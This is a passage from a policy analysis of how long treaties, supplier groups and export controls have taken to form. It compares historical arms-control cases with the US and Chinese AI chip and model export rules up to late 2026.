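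Resilience also works better against some dangers than others. Better disease surveillance and vaccine production would limit the damage from many biological attacks, even if governments could not identify the attacker. They would help much less against a superintelligence that no one could control, if such a system is possible. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan disagree with Yudkowsky and MIRI about how likely such a system is, and measuring how many months some developers are behind the leaders will not settle that disagreement.

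### Gaps of six, 12 and 24 months

The table assumes that governments begin serious talks in December 2026 and that the first developer reaches a dangerous capability in December 2027. It shows how the follower gap changes the deadline. The 18-month and 36-month agreements are illustrations, each counted from the first serious talks to working inspections. The last column assumes a 5 per cent chance each month that somebody steals the dangerous model.

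| Follower gap | Window closes without theft | Latest start for an 18-month agreement | Latest start for a 36-month agreement | Average window with possible theft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | June 2028 | December 2026 | June 2025 | 5.3 months |
| 12 months | December 2028 | June 2027 | December 2025 | 9.2 months |
| 24 months | December 2029 | June 2028 | December 2026 | 14.2 months |

With a six-month gap, governments that started at once would finish the shorter agreement just in time and the longer one 18 months late. If they waited for the capability to appear, they could finish the shorter agreement in time only with a 24-month gap, and they could not finish the longer one in time. An earlier arrival would change every date in the table. If the capability came in June 2027, which is within Amodei's range, governments that started at once would still finish the shorter agreement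 six months late with a six-month gap.

The risk of theft shortens the window most when the lead is longest. A 24-month lead is four times as long as a six-month lead, but the average window it gives is only 2.7 times as long once possible theft is included. By the end of 24 months, the chance that nobody has stolen the model is 29 per cent.

The leader could also stop when it reaches the dangerous capability, which extends the window from six months to twelve in Gan's main scenario. The benefit of a longer lead depends on how the leader got it. If the lead is steady at 24 months because the follower can copy very little, the follower needs about 48 months to catch a halted leader. If the leader has just made a breakthrough equal to 24 months of its usual progress, and the follower can still absorb its knowledge as quickly as before, the follower needs only about 21 months. A sudden breakthrough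 gives governments much less time than a lead of the same size that comes from good security.

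## How quickly past arms-control agreements formed

With a six-month follower gap, governments that begin serious talks a year before the first dangerous system have 18 months to produce an agreement with working inspections. Eleven well-known agreements give some idea of whether that is realistic. Nine limit weapons or reduce the risk of war, one deals with nuclear accidents, and one deals with the ozone layer.

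### Eleven agreements and three starting points

In the table below, a danger counts as recognised from the first prominent warning, official proposal or partial limit. Talks count as started from the first formal negotiation on the subject, even if it later broke down. Five of the agreements had no obvious trigger event.

| Agreement | Danger recognised | Trigger event | First formal talks | Signed | In force |
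|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty (large warships) | Dec 1920, US Senate resolution | none | Nov 1921 | Feb 1922 | Aug 1923 |
| US–Soviet hotline | Apr 1962, American proposal | Oct 1962, Cuban missile crisis | Dec 1962 | Jun 1963 | Jun 1963 |
| Partial Test Ban Treaty | Apr 1954, Indian call for a halt | Oct 1962, Cuban missile crisis | May 1955 | Aug 1963 | Oct 1963 |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | Oct 1958, Irish proposal | Oct 1964, first Chinese test | Aug 1965 | Jul 1968 | Mar 1970 |
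| Biological Weapons Convention | Jun 1925, ban on use | none | Jul 1969 | Apr 1972 | Mar 1975 |
| SALT I (long-range missiles and missile defences) | Jan 1964, American freeze proposal | none | Nov 1969 | May 1972 | Oct 1972 |
| Nuclear accident notification convention | Mar 1979, Three Mile Island accident | Apr 1986, Chernobyl | Jul 1986 | Sep 1986 | Oct 1986 |
| Montreal Protocol (ozone) | Jun 1974, scientific paper | May 1985, ozone hole reported | Jan 1982 | Sep 1987 | Jan 1989 |
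| INF Treaty (intermediate-range missiles) | Oct 1977, West German warning | none | Oct 1980 | Dec 1987 | Jun 1988 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Jun 1925, ban on use | Mar 1988, gas attack on Halabja, Iraq | Mar 1980 | Jan 1993 | Apr 1997 |
| Mine Ban Treaty | Oct 1980, partial limits | none | Oct 1996 | Dec 1997 | Mar 1999 |

The next table converts these dates into years elapsed, starting with the agreement that went fastest from first talks to entry into force. The first figure in each cell is the number of years to signature, and the second is the number of years to entry into force.

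| Agreement | From danger recognised | From trigger event | From first talks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accident notification | 7.5 / 7.6 | 0.4 / 0.5 | 0.2 / 0.3 |
| Hotline | 1.2 / 1.2 | 0.7 / 0.7 | 0.5 / 0.5 |
| Washington Naval Treaty | 1.1 / 2.7 | – | 0.2 / 1.8 |
| Mine Ban Treaty | 17.1 / 18.4 | – | 1.2 / 2.4 |
| SALT I | 8.3 / 8.7 | – | 2.5 / 2.9 |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | 9.7 / 11.4 | 3.7 / 5.4 | 2.9 / 4.5 |
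| Biological Weapons Convention | 46.8 / 49.8 | – | 2.8 / 5.7 |
| Montreal Protocol | 13.2 / 14.5 | 2.3 / 3.6 | 5.7 / 6.9 |
| INF Treaty | 10.1 / 10.6 | – | 7.1 / 7.6 |
| Partial Test Ban Treaty | 9.3 / 9.5 | 0.8 / 1.0 | 8.2 / 8.4 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 67.6 / 71.9 | 4.8 / 9.1 | 12.8 / 17.1 |
| **Median** | **9.7 / 10.6** | **1.6 / 2.3** | **2.8 / 4.5** |

The date on which a danger was recognised is the most debatable of the three. Governments had already renounced some gas weapons in 1899, for example, and counting from then would add 26 years to the figure for chemical weapons but leave the median unchanged. The trigger figures make governments look quicker to respond than they are, because historians pick out a trigger after an agreement has followed it and leave out the scares that led to nothing.

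The time from the start of talks to an agreement depends on whether we include earlier rounds that failed. If we count only the last round of the test ban, INF and ozone talks, the median time to signature falls from 2.8 years to 1.2, and the median time to entry into force falls from 4.5 years to 2.4.

If serious AI talks began in December 2026 and moved at the median pace, the agreement would enter into force in mid-2031, or around May 2029 at the faster pace of the last rounds. If the first dangerous system appeared in December 2027 and the next developer took 24 months to catch up, only the faster agreement would be in time. If the next developer took 12 months, both would be too late.

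Only two of the 11 agreements took effect within 18 months of the first talks, and neither limited a weapon. Inspections can also start long after an agreement takes effect. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, each country without nuclear weapons has to conclude a separate inspection agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Guest (2023), in *Prospects for AI safety agreements between countries*, found that after joining the treaty, richer countries took an average of 9.4 years to bring their inspection agreements into force.

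Guest, then at the research group Rethink Priorities, used such figures to forecast an American–Chinese agreement on AI training. He took a weighted average of five groups of past agreements, which gave 4.5 years from formal talks to signature. The inspection agreements raise this average considerably, although their figures measure something different. Without them, it falls to about 3.3 years, close to the median in the table. Guest guessed that frightened leaders would hurry, and settled on about four years from the scare to signature, with a range of two to eight. He put the chance that the two countries would negotiate seriously at only about 40 per cent, even if the scare reached both their publics and their leaders.

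### The test ban

In March 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific dropped fallout on inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat. A month later, India's prime minister called for a halt to testing. Official negotiations began in 1955 and went on for eight years, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Fact Sheet* (2017). Public worry grew meanwhile, especially after radioactive deposits turned up in American wheat and milk in 1959.

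The main dispute was about inspection. According to ADST (2016), an American archive of interviews with diplomats, Western governments thought that an agreement without rigorous checks would set a bad precedent for later ones. Seismographs could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so Western negotiators wanted inspectors to visit suspicious sites. The Soviet Union saw such visits as spying. By early 1963 the Americans wanted seven visits a year and the Soviets would allow three.

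In July 1963, nine months after the Cuban missile crisis, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev signalled that he would accept a ban on nuclear tests everywhere except underground. Each side could detect explosions in the air, in space or under water from outside the other's territory, so this exception removed the need for the inspections that worried Moscow, as the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* explains.

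American, British and Soviet negotiators met in Moscow on 15 July 1963 and initialled the Limited Test Ban Treaty ten days later. Their governments signed it on 5 August. The US Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19 after hearings and almost three weeks of floor debate, and it took effect on 10 October, according to Atomic Archive's *Limited Test Ban Treaty (1963)*.

The treaty negotiated in ten days had been on offer in some form for four years. President Eisenhower had proposed a ban on atmospheric tests in 1959, and the United States and Britain had put forward a draft of much the same treaty in August 1962. The Cuban missile crisis probably helped change Khrushchev's mind, but so did his worsening quarrel with China, and nobody can say how much each contributed.

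Agreeing quickly also meant leaving underground tests out of the treaty. The two superpowers continued those tests for almost three decades, so the treaty reduced fallout much more than it slowed the arms race. Governments adopted a ban on all tests in September 1996, with an elaborate system for detecting violations, but it has still not entered into force.

### The notification convention after Chernobyl

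The Chernobyl reactor exploded on 26 April 1986. The Soviet government said nothing in public until the evening of 28 April, after workers at a Swedish nuclear plant had detected radioactive material from abroad. In mid-May the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, proposed an international system of prompt warnings.

After the Chernobyl explosion in April 1986, government experts met at the IAEA in Vienna on 21 July and drafted a convention on early notification of nuclear accidents in less than four weeks. Governments adopted it on 26 September, exactly five months after the explosion. It took effect a month later because it required the consent of only three states. Member countries must tell the IAEA and any state that might be affected when and where an accident happened if its radiation could cross a border.

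Almost everything favoured a quick agreement. Fallout had just crossed a dozen borders, and the Soviet Union wanted to repair its reputation. The IAEA could also work from the voluntary guidelines on accident reports it had published in January 1985. Above all, the convention required very little of countries, which did not have to close a reactor, change a design or admit an inspector.

An attempt at binding rules on how countries run their reactors took much longer. The Convention on Nuclear Safety opened for signature in September 1994, more than eight years after Chernobyl, and entered into force in October 1996. Even then, it relied on countries reviewing each other's reports.

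After an AI incident, countries could probably agree within months that they must report similar incidents. A limit on training would probably take longer, because it is more like a rule about which reactors countries may build.

### The Chemical Weapons Convention

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of chemical and biological weapons in war but let countries keep making them. In 1968 Britain proposed dealing with biological weapons first, as the easier case. Governments agreed on a biological weapons convention in under three years of formal talks. It helped that President Nixon had decided to give up the American biological weapons programme and that the convention created no inspectorate. Governments also promised in the convention to keep negotiating about chemical weapons.

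A ban on chemical weapons was harder because armies still valued them and because factories use some of the same ingredients to make products such as pesticides and ink. Governments wanted to inspect commercial plants as well as arsenals. A working group in Geneva began discussing a ban in 1980. In 1984 the United States proposed short-notice inspections almost anywhere, but the Soviet Union refused. When the Soviet Union accepted the principle in 1987, American officials began to worry about what foreign inspectors might see in the United States. The final text allows a country to cover sensitive equipment during an inspection.

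In March 1988 Iraqi forces killed thousands of people with gas in the Kurdish town of Halabja. The attack made the need for a ban obvious, but governments still disagreed about inspections and did not sign the Chemical Weapons Convention for another four years and ten months. By then the Cold War had ended and the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed to destroy most of their chemical weapons. The convention needed 65 ratifications to take effect, and it entered into force in April 1997.

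The slow negotiations produced a much stronger agreement, the Chemical Weapons Convention, than the quick ones did. The convention has a permanent inspectorate and 193 parties, and its members have destroyed all the stocks they declared, the last in the United States in July 2023. It has not stopped every violation, as Syria's use of chemical weapons showed.

### What separated fast from slow

Having few parties helps but does not guarantee speed. The hotline needed two parties and the test ban three, but the INF Treaty also had only two, and they took seven years to sign it. The Mine Ban Treaty attracted 122 signatures about 14 months after Canada challenged other governments to negotiate one. Its supporters could move quickly because they went ahead without the United States, Russia and China. An AI agreement made this way would fail its purpose if the absent countries had the most capable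 developers.

A recent scare can end a long delay, especially when a draft already exists. For *Evolution of Treaties*, Bennett (2025) interviewed 21 negotiators and other specialists and examined ten treaties in detail. He found that most took decades to make, and that the technical work was often finished years before a political opening arrived. The test ban, the notification convention and the Montreal Protocol all fit this pattern. In the ozone case, governments signed a general convention two months before scientists reported the hole over Antarctica. The convention required no cuts in the chemicals responsible, but it gave governments a framework to which they could add limits.

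Governments do not always need a scare to agree on arms control. Leicht attributes the Washington Naval Treaty to a change in incentives, since Britain could no longer afford the race and the United States had little need for more ships. This suggests that an AI agreement might also come about if the cost of competing became high enough. But the naval race continued for years after the First World War before the incentives changed.

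Simple rules also save time. A country can agree to send a warning or to stop testing nuclear bombs in the atmosphere without counting every warhead it owns. Bennett found that governments agree more easily to limit behaviour than numbers of weapons, and more easily on weapons that are already losing their military value. He found agreement harder when a technology has both civilian and military uses, or when a treaty seems designed to keep the leading countries ahead. An agreement on AI training would have both disadvantages.

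The clearest divide in the table is between agreements that rely on inspectors and those that do not. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, the INF Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention, which all provide for on-site inspections, took 4.5, 7.6 and 17.1 years respectively from first talks to entry into force. None of the five agreements that took effect within three years relied on an inspectorate. In a wider study of 128 arms-control agreements from 1817 to 2021, the Alva Myrdal Centre (2026) at Uppsala University found that 40 per cent of the regulated weapons have no oversight.

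Inspections seem to delay agreements mostly before signature. *Signed but Not Sealed* (Andersson Sundén, Sánchez García and colleagues, 2026) found no significant relationship between the number of verification measures in an agreement and the share of countries that sign it but never ratify it. If anything, countries were slightly more likely to ratify agreements with more checks. Andersson Sundén and colleagues think domestic politics matters more, particularly in the United States, where a treaty needs a two-thirds vote in the Senate. Delay is dangerous because a new government may not want what the old one signed.

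Negotiators can avoid ratification by making a political agreement instead of a treaty, as they did with Iran in 2015. Such an agreement can take effect sooner, but a later president can abandon it just as easily, as President Trump did in 2018.

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) considers START, the 1991 nuclear treaty, perhaps the closest precedent for limits on advanced AI because of its technical detail and sophisticated checks. START took nine years to negotiate. It then took more than three years to enter into force, partly because the Soviet Union collapsed in the meantime. New START, the last treaty in that line, expired in February 2026.

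### The Baruch Plan

The most ambitious attempt to control a new technology in advance failed in less than a year. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) describes how the United States came to propose it. In September 1944, before anyone had tested an atomic bomb, two senior government scientists warned that other countries could catch up within four years. They suggested freely exchanging scientific information and creating an international body with the right to inspect.

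The bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945 made much bolder ideas for arms control respectable. By March 1946, a group of experts that included the physicist Robert Oppenheimer had written a plan for the State Department. They argued that inspections alone would not be enough because peaceful and military work were so similar. Under their plan, a United Nations authority would own the world's uranium and run every dangerous plant, and the United States would hand over its bombs and factories in stages.

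Bernard Baruch, a financier and President Truman's negotiator, presented a harsher version on 14 June 1946. He added swift punishment for violators, which Security Council members could not veto, and left mining to private companies. As a first step, he wanted a survey of Soviet uranium and other resources. The United States would have learned most of what it wanted to know from that survey, and could then have backed out while it still had its bombs.

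Five days later the Soviet Union proposed the reverse order, in which countries would first ban atomic weapons and destroy them within three months. Each country would punish violators under its own laws. In December, ten members of the UN's atomic energy commission voted for the American plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which everyone understood as a veto. *You need to know about the Baruch Plan*, an essay on LessWrong, follows the remaining talks to 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its own bomb.

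Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure overdetermined, meaning that any one of several causes would have been enough. Stalin was committed to building a bomb and opposed letting in foreign inspectors. Many American officials thought the bomb gave them power over the Soviet Union and expected to keep their monopoly for a long time. General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, believed the Soviets lacked good uranium and the industry to use it. The two governments were also quarrelling over Europe and Iran, and by mid-1946 both were negotiating largely for propaganda.

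The Baruch Plan failed mainly because the United States and the Soviet Union wanted different things, and neither could accept the order in which the other proposed to disarm. Slow diplomacy was not a main cause. When the plan failed in December 1946, the American nuclear monopoly had more than two and a half years left. An agreement negotiated at the pace of the Biological Weapons Convention would have been signed at about the time of the first Soviet test.

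The episode is also somewhat encouraging. Just over ten months after Hiroshima, the United States, then the only country with the bomb, officially proposed to give it up under international control. A frightening demonstration can quickly turn a radical idea into official policy, though it cannot make a rival accept that policy.

### Agreements that were never made

Governments signed all 11 agreements in the table, and all 11 took effect. The table leaves out failed attempts, which have no formation time, so it makes arms control look faster than it is.

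*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) explains why so many attempts at arms control fail. States could often save money by agreeing to limit their weapons, and a state can usually prove that it is complying by letting the other side inspect. But inspectors may also discover where a base is weak or how a factory works, and their government can use that knowledge in a war. An agreement therefore needs enough openness to catch cheating, but not so much that the inspected country becomes unsafe.

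Coe and Vaynman put this into a model with two states, one of which might arm in secret. In each period an attempt costs *k* and succeeds with probability *λ*. Success is worth *G* more to the cheat than what it would get if the agreement collapsed. By keeping the agreement it can earn a reward of up to *S*, which it loses if the other state finds out. If *τ* is the chance that monitoring detects an attempt before it succeeds, and later payoffs count as much as earlier ones, the agreement can deter cheating only if

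[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)] *S* ≥ *λG* − *k*

Suppose *G* is five times *S*, *k* is a tenth of *S*, and an attempt has a 10 per cent chance of success in each period. Monitoring then has to catch at least a third of attempts in each period, or at least 88 per cent if the chance of success doubles to 20 per cent. AI that speeds up AI research would raise the chance of success, because a secret project would need less time to produce something decisive.

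More openness raises *τ*, but beyond some level the inspecting state would learn so much that it would prefer to attack or rearm. If deterring cheating takes more openness than that, no agreement is possible. Coe and Vaynman find this tension in arms races that account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over the past two centuries.

Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships but not aircraft or armies. A battleship took years to build in an open yard, where spies could see it, but a factory that made airliners could switch to bombers. Inspectors could have checked, but Britain refused to admit them because it did not want others to learn how few military supplies it had.

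An American proposal to freeze missile numbers failed in 1964. SALT I succeeded in 1972, after the United States and the Soviet Union had learned to count each other's missile silos by satellite, much as spies had earlier monitored shipyards.

The INF Treaty shows that negotiators can sometimes find a way to verify compliance without exposing weapon designs. The missiles it covered were small and mobile, so satellites could not track them. The United States at first demanded inspections at any time and place, then realised it could not accept the same inspections at home. In the second round of talks, the two sides agreed on a narrower system that included a sensor at a factory gate. The sensor could show whether a departing missile was a banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones.

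In these terms, a giant data centre resembles a battleship, but the work its chips do resembles an aircraft factory's, because inspectors could not check it without coming close to guarded secrets. A device that reported only the size of a training run would do the same job as the INF sensor. In the model, if checking revealed nothing else of military use, an agreement would be possible however tempting it was to cheat. On Coe and Vaynman's theory, governments therefore have a strong reason to fund such devices before they start to negotiate.

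### How far the precedents apply to AI

Most of the agreements in the table came after the weapons they covered had spread. Five countries had tested nuclear bombs before the Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature, and the INF Treaty removed missiles that both sides had already deployed. These late agreements were still useful because the world could survive a few more warheads or gas shells. A treaty meant to stop the first uncontrollable AI would fail if it came after that AI was built.

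Governments have sometimes agreed to restrict weapons before deploying them. The United States and the Soviet Union each proposed a treaty on outer space in June 1966. They signed the result in January 1967, and it took effect that October. The treaty bans nuclear weapons in orbit, where neither side had placed any. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, cites the 1995 ban on blinding lasers as another example, but notes that it does not forbid developing them. In both cases governments gave up something they had little wish to build, which is not true of advanced AI.

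AI is also worth a lot of money. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that governments controlled early nuclear technology, whose economic value was still unclear, whereas private companies develop AI and sell it worldwide. They add that AI's dangers are harder to see. After Hiroshima, people could understand the danger of nuclear weapons without a theory, but some of the accidents that AI researchers fear can sound far-fetched until they happen.

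Industries with valuable products have accepted limits before. Makers of refrigerators and spray cans depended on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, but by the mid-1980s manufacturers could see substitutes coming. The first version of the Montreal Protocol required cutting the main chemicals by only about half by the end of the century, and it restricted trade with countries that stayed out. The Chemical Weapons Convention let companies keep making nearly all their civilian products under inspection. Companies that hope to build superintelligence would have no obvious substitute for it under a ban, although they could still be allowed to sell today's AI.

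AI would also keep changing after governments signed an agreement. The Alva Myrdal Centre (2026) notes that the inspection rules of the Chemical Weapons Convention still largely work because chemical weapons have changed little since 1997, while AI capabilities change every six to 24 months. At the median pace from first talks to entry into force, AI would go through at least two such cycles, and perhaps nine, before the rules took effect. The Montreal Protocol offers a partial solution because its members can tighten the limits on chemicals already covered without ratifying a new treaty, and they have done so repeatedly. This let them start with a weak agreement in 1987 and strengthen it as the evidence and the substitutes improved.

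## How quickly export controls formed, from the Cold War to AI chips

Export controls avoid several of the steps that slow treaties down. A government usually already has the legal power to block a sale, and it does not need the consent of the buyer's country. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can issue an "interim final rule", which takes effect before the bureau takes public comments. Companies must then apply for a licence to export a listed product, and officials can refuse.

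American export controls also cover many chips that foreign factories make with American software or equipment, so US officials can stop a Taiwanese factory from making an advanced processor for a Chinese customer. They have less power over foreign goods that contain no American technology. Buyers can turn to other sellers that do not adopt similar rules, and governments have formed supplier groups to prevent this.

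### Six supplier groups

Each member of a supplier group writes the agreed list of goods into its own regulations. The table shows how long the main groups took to reach common rules after a starting event.

| Group | Goods | Starting event | Common rules | Years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoCom | strategic goods for communist countries | Jun 1948, Berlin blockade | Jan 1950 | 1.5 |
| Zangger Committee | nuclear material and equipment | Mar 1970, Non-Proliferation Treaty in force | Sep 1974 | 4.5 |
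| Nuclear Suppliers Group | the same, on stricter terms | May 1974, Indian nuclear test | Jan 1976 | 1.7 |
| Missile Technology Control Regime | missiles and their parts | Nov 1982, American decision to seek controls | Apr 1987 | 4.4 |
| Australia Group | ingredients of chemical weapons | Mar 1984, UN experts confirm gas attacks in Iran | May 1991 | 7.2 |
| Wassenaar Arrangement | weapons and goods with military uses | Mar 1994, end of CoCom | Nov 1996 | 2.6 |

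The median is about 3.5 years, longer than the 2.3 years between trigger event and entry into force for the six arms-control agreements that had a clear trigger. But those six include a hotline and a promise to report nuclear accidents, so comparing agreements about the same weapons is fairer. The Nuclear Suppliers Group had common rules 20 months after India's nuclear test, whereas the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect more than five years after China's. Chemical suppliers first met 15 months after the UN experts' report on gas attacks, and the Chemical Weapons Convention entered into force 13 years after the report. Supplier groups avoid the delay of ratification, but their members still have to bargain over whose companies will lose sales.

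CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, was the quickest to form. *Multilateral Export Control Policy*, a chapter of a 1979 study for the US Congress, describes how the United States, Britain and France first agreed among themselves and then secretly approached other European governments. They finished the framework in November 1949, probably without writing anything down, and the committee began work on 1 January 1950 with seven members. The political scientist Mastanduno notes that it later included every NATO country except Iceland, plus Japan and Australia.

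CoCom was not based on a treaty and had no power to punish anyone. The 1979 study attributes the allies' early cooperation mainly to American money. In 1949 Western Europe received almost $6.3 billion in American aid, while its trade with Eastern Europe was only about $1.8 billion. The list of banned goods grew from 86 items in November 1949 to 285 in January 1952, during the Korean War. After the war ended and aid declined, the members cut the list to 118 items by July 1958.

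A member that wanted to sell a banned item needed every other member's approval, but by the 1970s they often gave it. The value of approved exceptions rose from $11 million in 1967 to $214 million in 1977. The United States, which had the strictest national export list, made about half the requests, many of them for computers. Some companies sold banned items without approval. In the early 1980s, a Toshiba subsidiary secretly sold the Soviet Union machine tools that could make quieter submarine propellers.

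The nuclear groups formed at very different speeds. The Zangger Committee first met in 1971 to work out which exports the Non-Proliferation Treaty covered, and took more than three years to publish a list. In May 1974 India tested a bomb that used plutonium from a reactor Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Seven suppliers began meeting in London in April 1975 and exchanged letters accepting a common policy in January 1976. They included France, which had not joined the treaty, and the Soviet Union. But after publishing its guidelines in 1978, the group did not meet again until 1991, when inspectors were uncovering a secret Iraqi programme that had bought much of its equipment from companies in member countries.

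Chemical weapons controls show how much faster one government can act than a group. The United States restricted exports of five chemicals to Iran and Iraq within days of the UN report in March 1984. Other governments adopted different lists, so buyers could look for the weakest one. To deal with this, Australia called the first joint meeting of what became the Australia Group in June 1985. The members coordinated some controls early, but they did not all agree to license the full list of 50 chemicals until 1991. If the end point is the first meeting, the Australia Group took 1.2 years and the median for the six groups falls to about 2.1 years.

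No comparable scare prompted the missile regime, and its seven founding members took more than four years to agree on it, even though all were rich allies. When CoCom closed in March 1994, its members kept most of their national controls while they negotiated a successor that would include Russia. That successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, began using its control lists in November 1996, but each member decides for itself whether to approve a sale. Changes to the lists require consensus, so Russia can veto them. The United States therefore had little to gain from proposing controls on China through Wassenaar in 2022, and it began by acting alone.

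### The controls on AI chips

On 7 October 2022 BIS restricted sales to China of the most powerful AI chips and of the tools for making advanced ones. The whole rule was in force within two weeks. The chip restrictions needed little foreign help because American companies designed nearly all of these chips. The tool restrictions needed Dutch and Japanese help because the Dutch company ASML and Japanese firms such as Tokyo Electron made some of the most important machines.

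The three governments reached an understanding in January 2023 without publishing a joint text. Japan's controls took effect on 23 July, nine and a half months after the American rule, and the Dutch ones on 1 September, almost eleven months after it. This was faster than any group in the table. It helped that the Dutch had already refused to let ASML sell China its most advanced machines. *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* (Chhabra, 2025), testimony to a Senate subcommittee by Anthropic's head of national security, says the first Trump administration had sought that restriction.

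The delay gave Chinese companies time to stock up. China's share of ASML's machine sales rose from 14 per cent in 2022 to 29 per cent in 2023, though part of the increase came from old orders. Nvidia designed chips for China that fell just below the American limits, and BIS took a year to respond. A rule in force from 17 November 2023 changed the limits and required companies to give notice before exporting certain chips just under them, according to *More products and countries added to export restrictions on advanced chips*, a trade-law bulletin. By then many of the chips Nvidia had designed for China had arrived there. DeepSeek trained the model underlying R1 on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips, which could be legally sold in China until that autumn.

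The most ambitious rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), never came into use. Usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, it appeared in the Federal Register on 15 January 2025, five days before President Biden left office. It sorted countries into tiers for access to chips and restricted exports of the parameters of some advanced closed models. Companies had until 15 May to comply (Hogan Lovells, *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors*). Two days before the deadline, after protests from industry and allied governments, the Trump administration announced it would not enforce the rule.

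NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* reported that the announcement dropping the rule also left an opening for Chinese companies to obtain advanced chips outside China, and that nobody knows how many they received in the following year. In guidance dated 31 May 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) told exporters that they still needed licences for such sales, because the requirement predated the rule. Data centres could keep the chips they already had.

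The US government also changed its policy on direct sales to China. In April 2025 it blocked the H20, a weaker chip Nvidia had made for Chinese customers, and in July it reversed the decision. Chhabra urged senators on 2 December 2025 not to allow exports of the much stronger H200. On 15 January 2026, BIS stopped presuming it would refuse licences for chips of this class and began judging each application separately. Exporters must certify that there are enough chips for American buyers, have the chips tested in the United States, and guard against misuse by remote customers, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS revises license review policy for advanced computing commodities*.

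Chinese companies could use chips without importing them, because American law covered the sale of chips but not the renting of computing time on them. Anthropic cited a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their main models in data centres in South-East Asia. On 15 November 2026, more than four years after the first chip controls, BIS announced a rule against this practice that took effect on 19 November. Stan (2026) reports in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* that exporters now also need a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the recipient is an American company.

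The rule still allows some renting. It applies when a data centre, or a linked group of them, provides Chinese companies with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it handles. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s. At the pace of DeepSeek's run, a cluster of that size would need about six weeks to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, the maximum for a training run under MIRI's draft treaty, and about five months to train the model underlying R1. MIRI assumes faster training in its timetable, which would cut the six weeks to about 16 days. Data centres that already served Chinese customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. The comment period will stay open until 19 January, two months after the rule became binding, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU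 Remote Access* (2026), a client note from the law firm Morrison Foerster.

### China's controls

On 16 October 2026, China proposed export controls of its own on 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that the draft would ban exports of the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, and of AI agents that serve defence or critical infrastructure. The commerce ministry said one aim was to prevent the misuse of AI that can write and modify malicious software on its own, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026).

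Exporters had to start registering certain transfers on the day the draft appeared, even though the public could comment until 15 November. Six days later, an account linked to state television said that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to release models openly and license them abroad, according to *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026). Such fast registration suggests that the requirement will not delay many releases. The draft also exempts anything already public and promises simpler licensing for open-source exports. Foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites and apps. The controls would let the Chinese government see what is leaving the country, and perhaps stop an especially dangerous model, but they would do little to slow the ordinary spread of open-weight models.

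### Whether the controls slowed anyone

The American controls have probably limited Chinese developers' access to computing power. According to an analysis that Anthropic cites, Huawei, China's leading maker of AI chips, would produce 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. Chinese executives have called the shortage of chips a main obstacle, and one said that getting restricted American chips would make a "huge, really huge" difference. Anthropic competes with these companies, but the executives had little reason to exaggerate their own weakness in public.

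It is harder to show how much the shortage slowed progress. Chhabra asks where China would be without the controls, which is the right comparison, but nobody can observe what would have happened. American companies would probably have bought more chips anyway, because they have more money. Chinese models have stayed within months of the leading models despite four years of controls, partly because Chinese developers also learn from published research and the output of American models, which chip controls do not restrict.

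They have also obtained many restricted chips. American prosecutors charged a co-founder of Supermicro, a server maker, and two other people with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. At roughly $30,000 per H100, ignoring the cost of the rest of the server, that would be more than 80,000 chips. Anthropic also cites American officials and press reports that DeepSeek trained its latest model on chips banned from sale to China. Controls evaded on this scale may still raise the cost of training and make chip supply less reliable, but we cannot learn from them what well-enforced controls would achieve.

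The rule on remote access is a better test because it closes a route that some companies depended on. Moonshot, the developer of Kimi, expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all access to overseas computing, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). The article also says the rule could delay Z.ai's next large model, GLM-5.5, until 2027.

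A rough calculation shows how much further Moonshot would fall behind if it released models less often. Suppose each new model arrives two months behind the best American one, as its last did, and falls another month behind for every month until the next. With releases every six months, the company would be five months behind on average and eight at worst. With yearly releases, these figures would rise to eight and 14. The average would be higher if a shortage of chips also made each new model weaker. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, estimates that the lag could reach nine months.

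All this is still a forecast, and Moonshot may keep some of its rented chips, since the rule allows licences and exempts smaller amounts of computing. A company that depends on foreign chips also has a reason to predict serious harm while officials are collecting comments. The market did react quickly. The Business Times reported that data centres in Asia were looking for American customers to replace Chinese ones, and that the price of renting Nvidia's B300 chip had fallen 7 per cent since the end of October. The fall is consistent with shrinking Chinese demand, though other things could have lowered the price.

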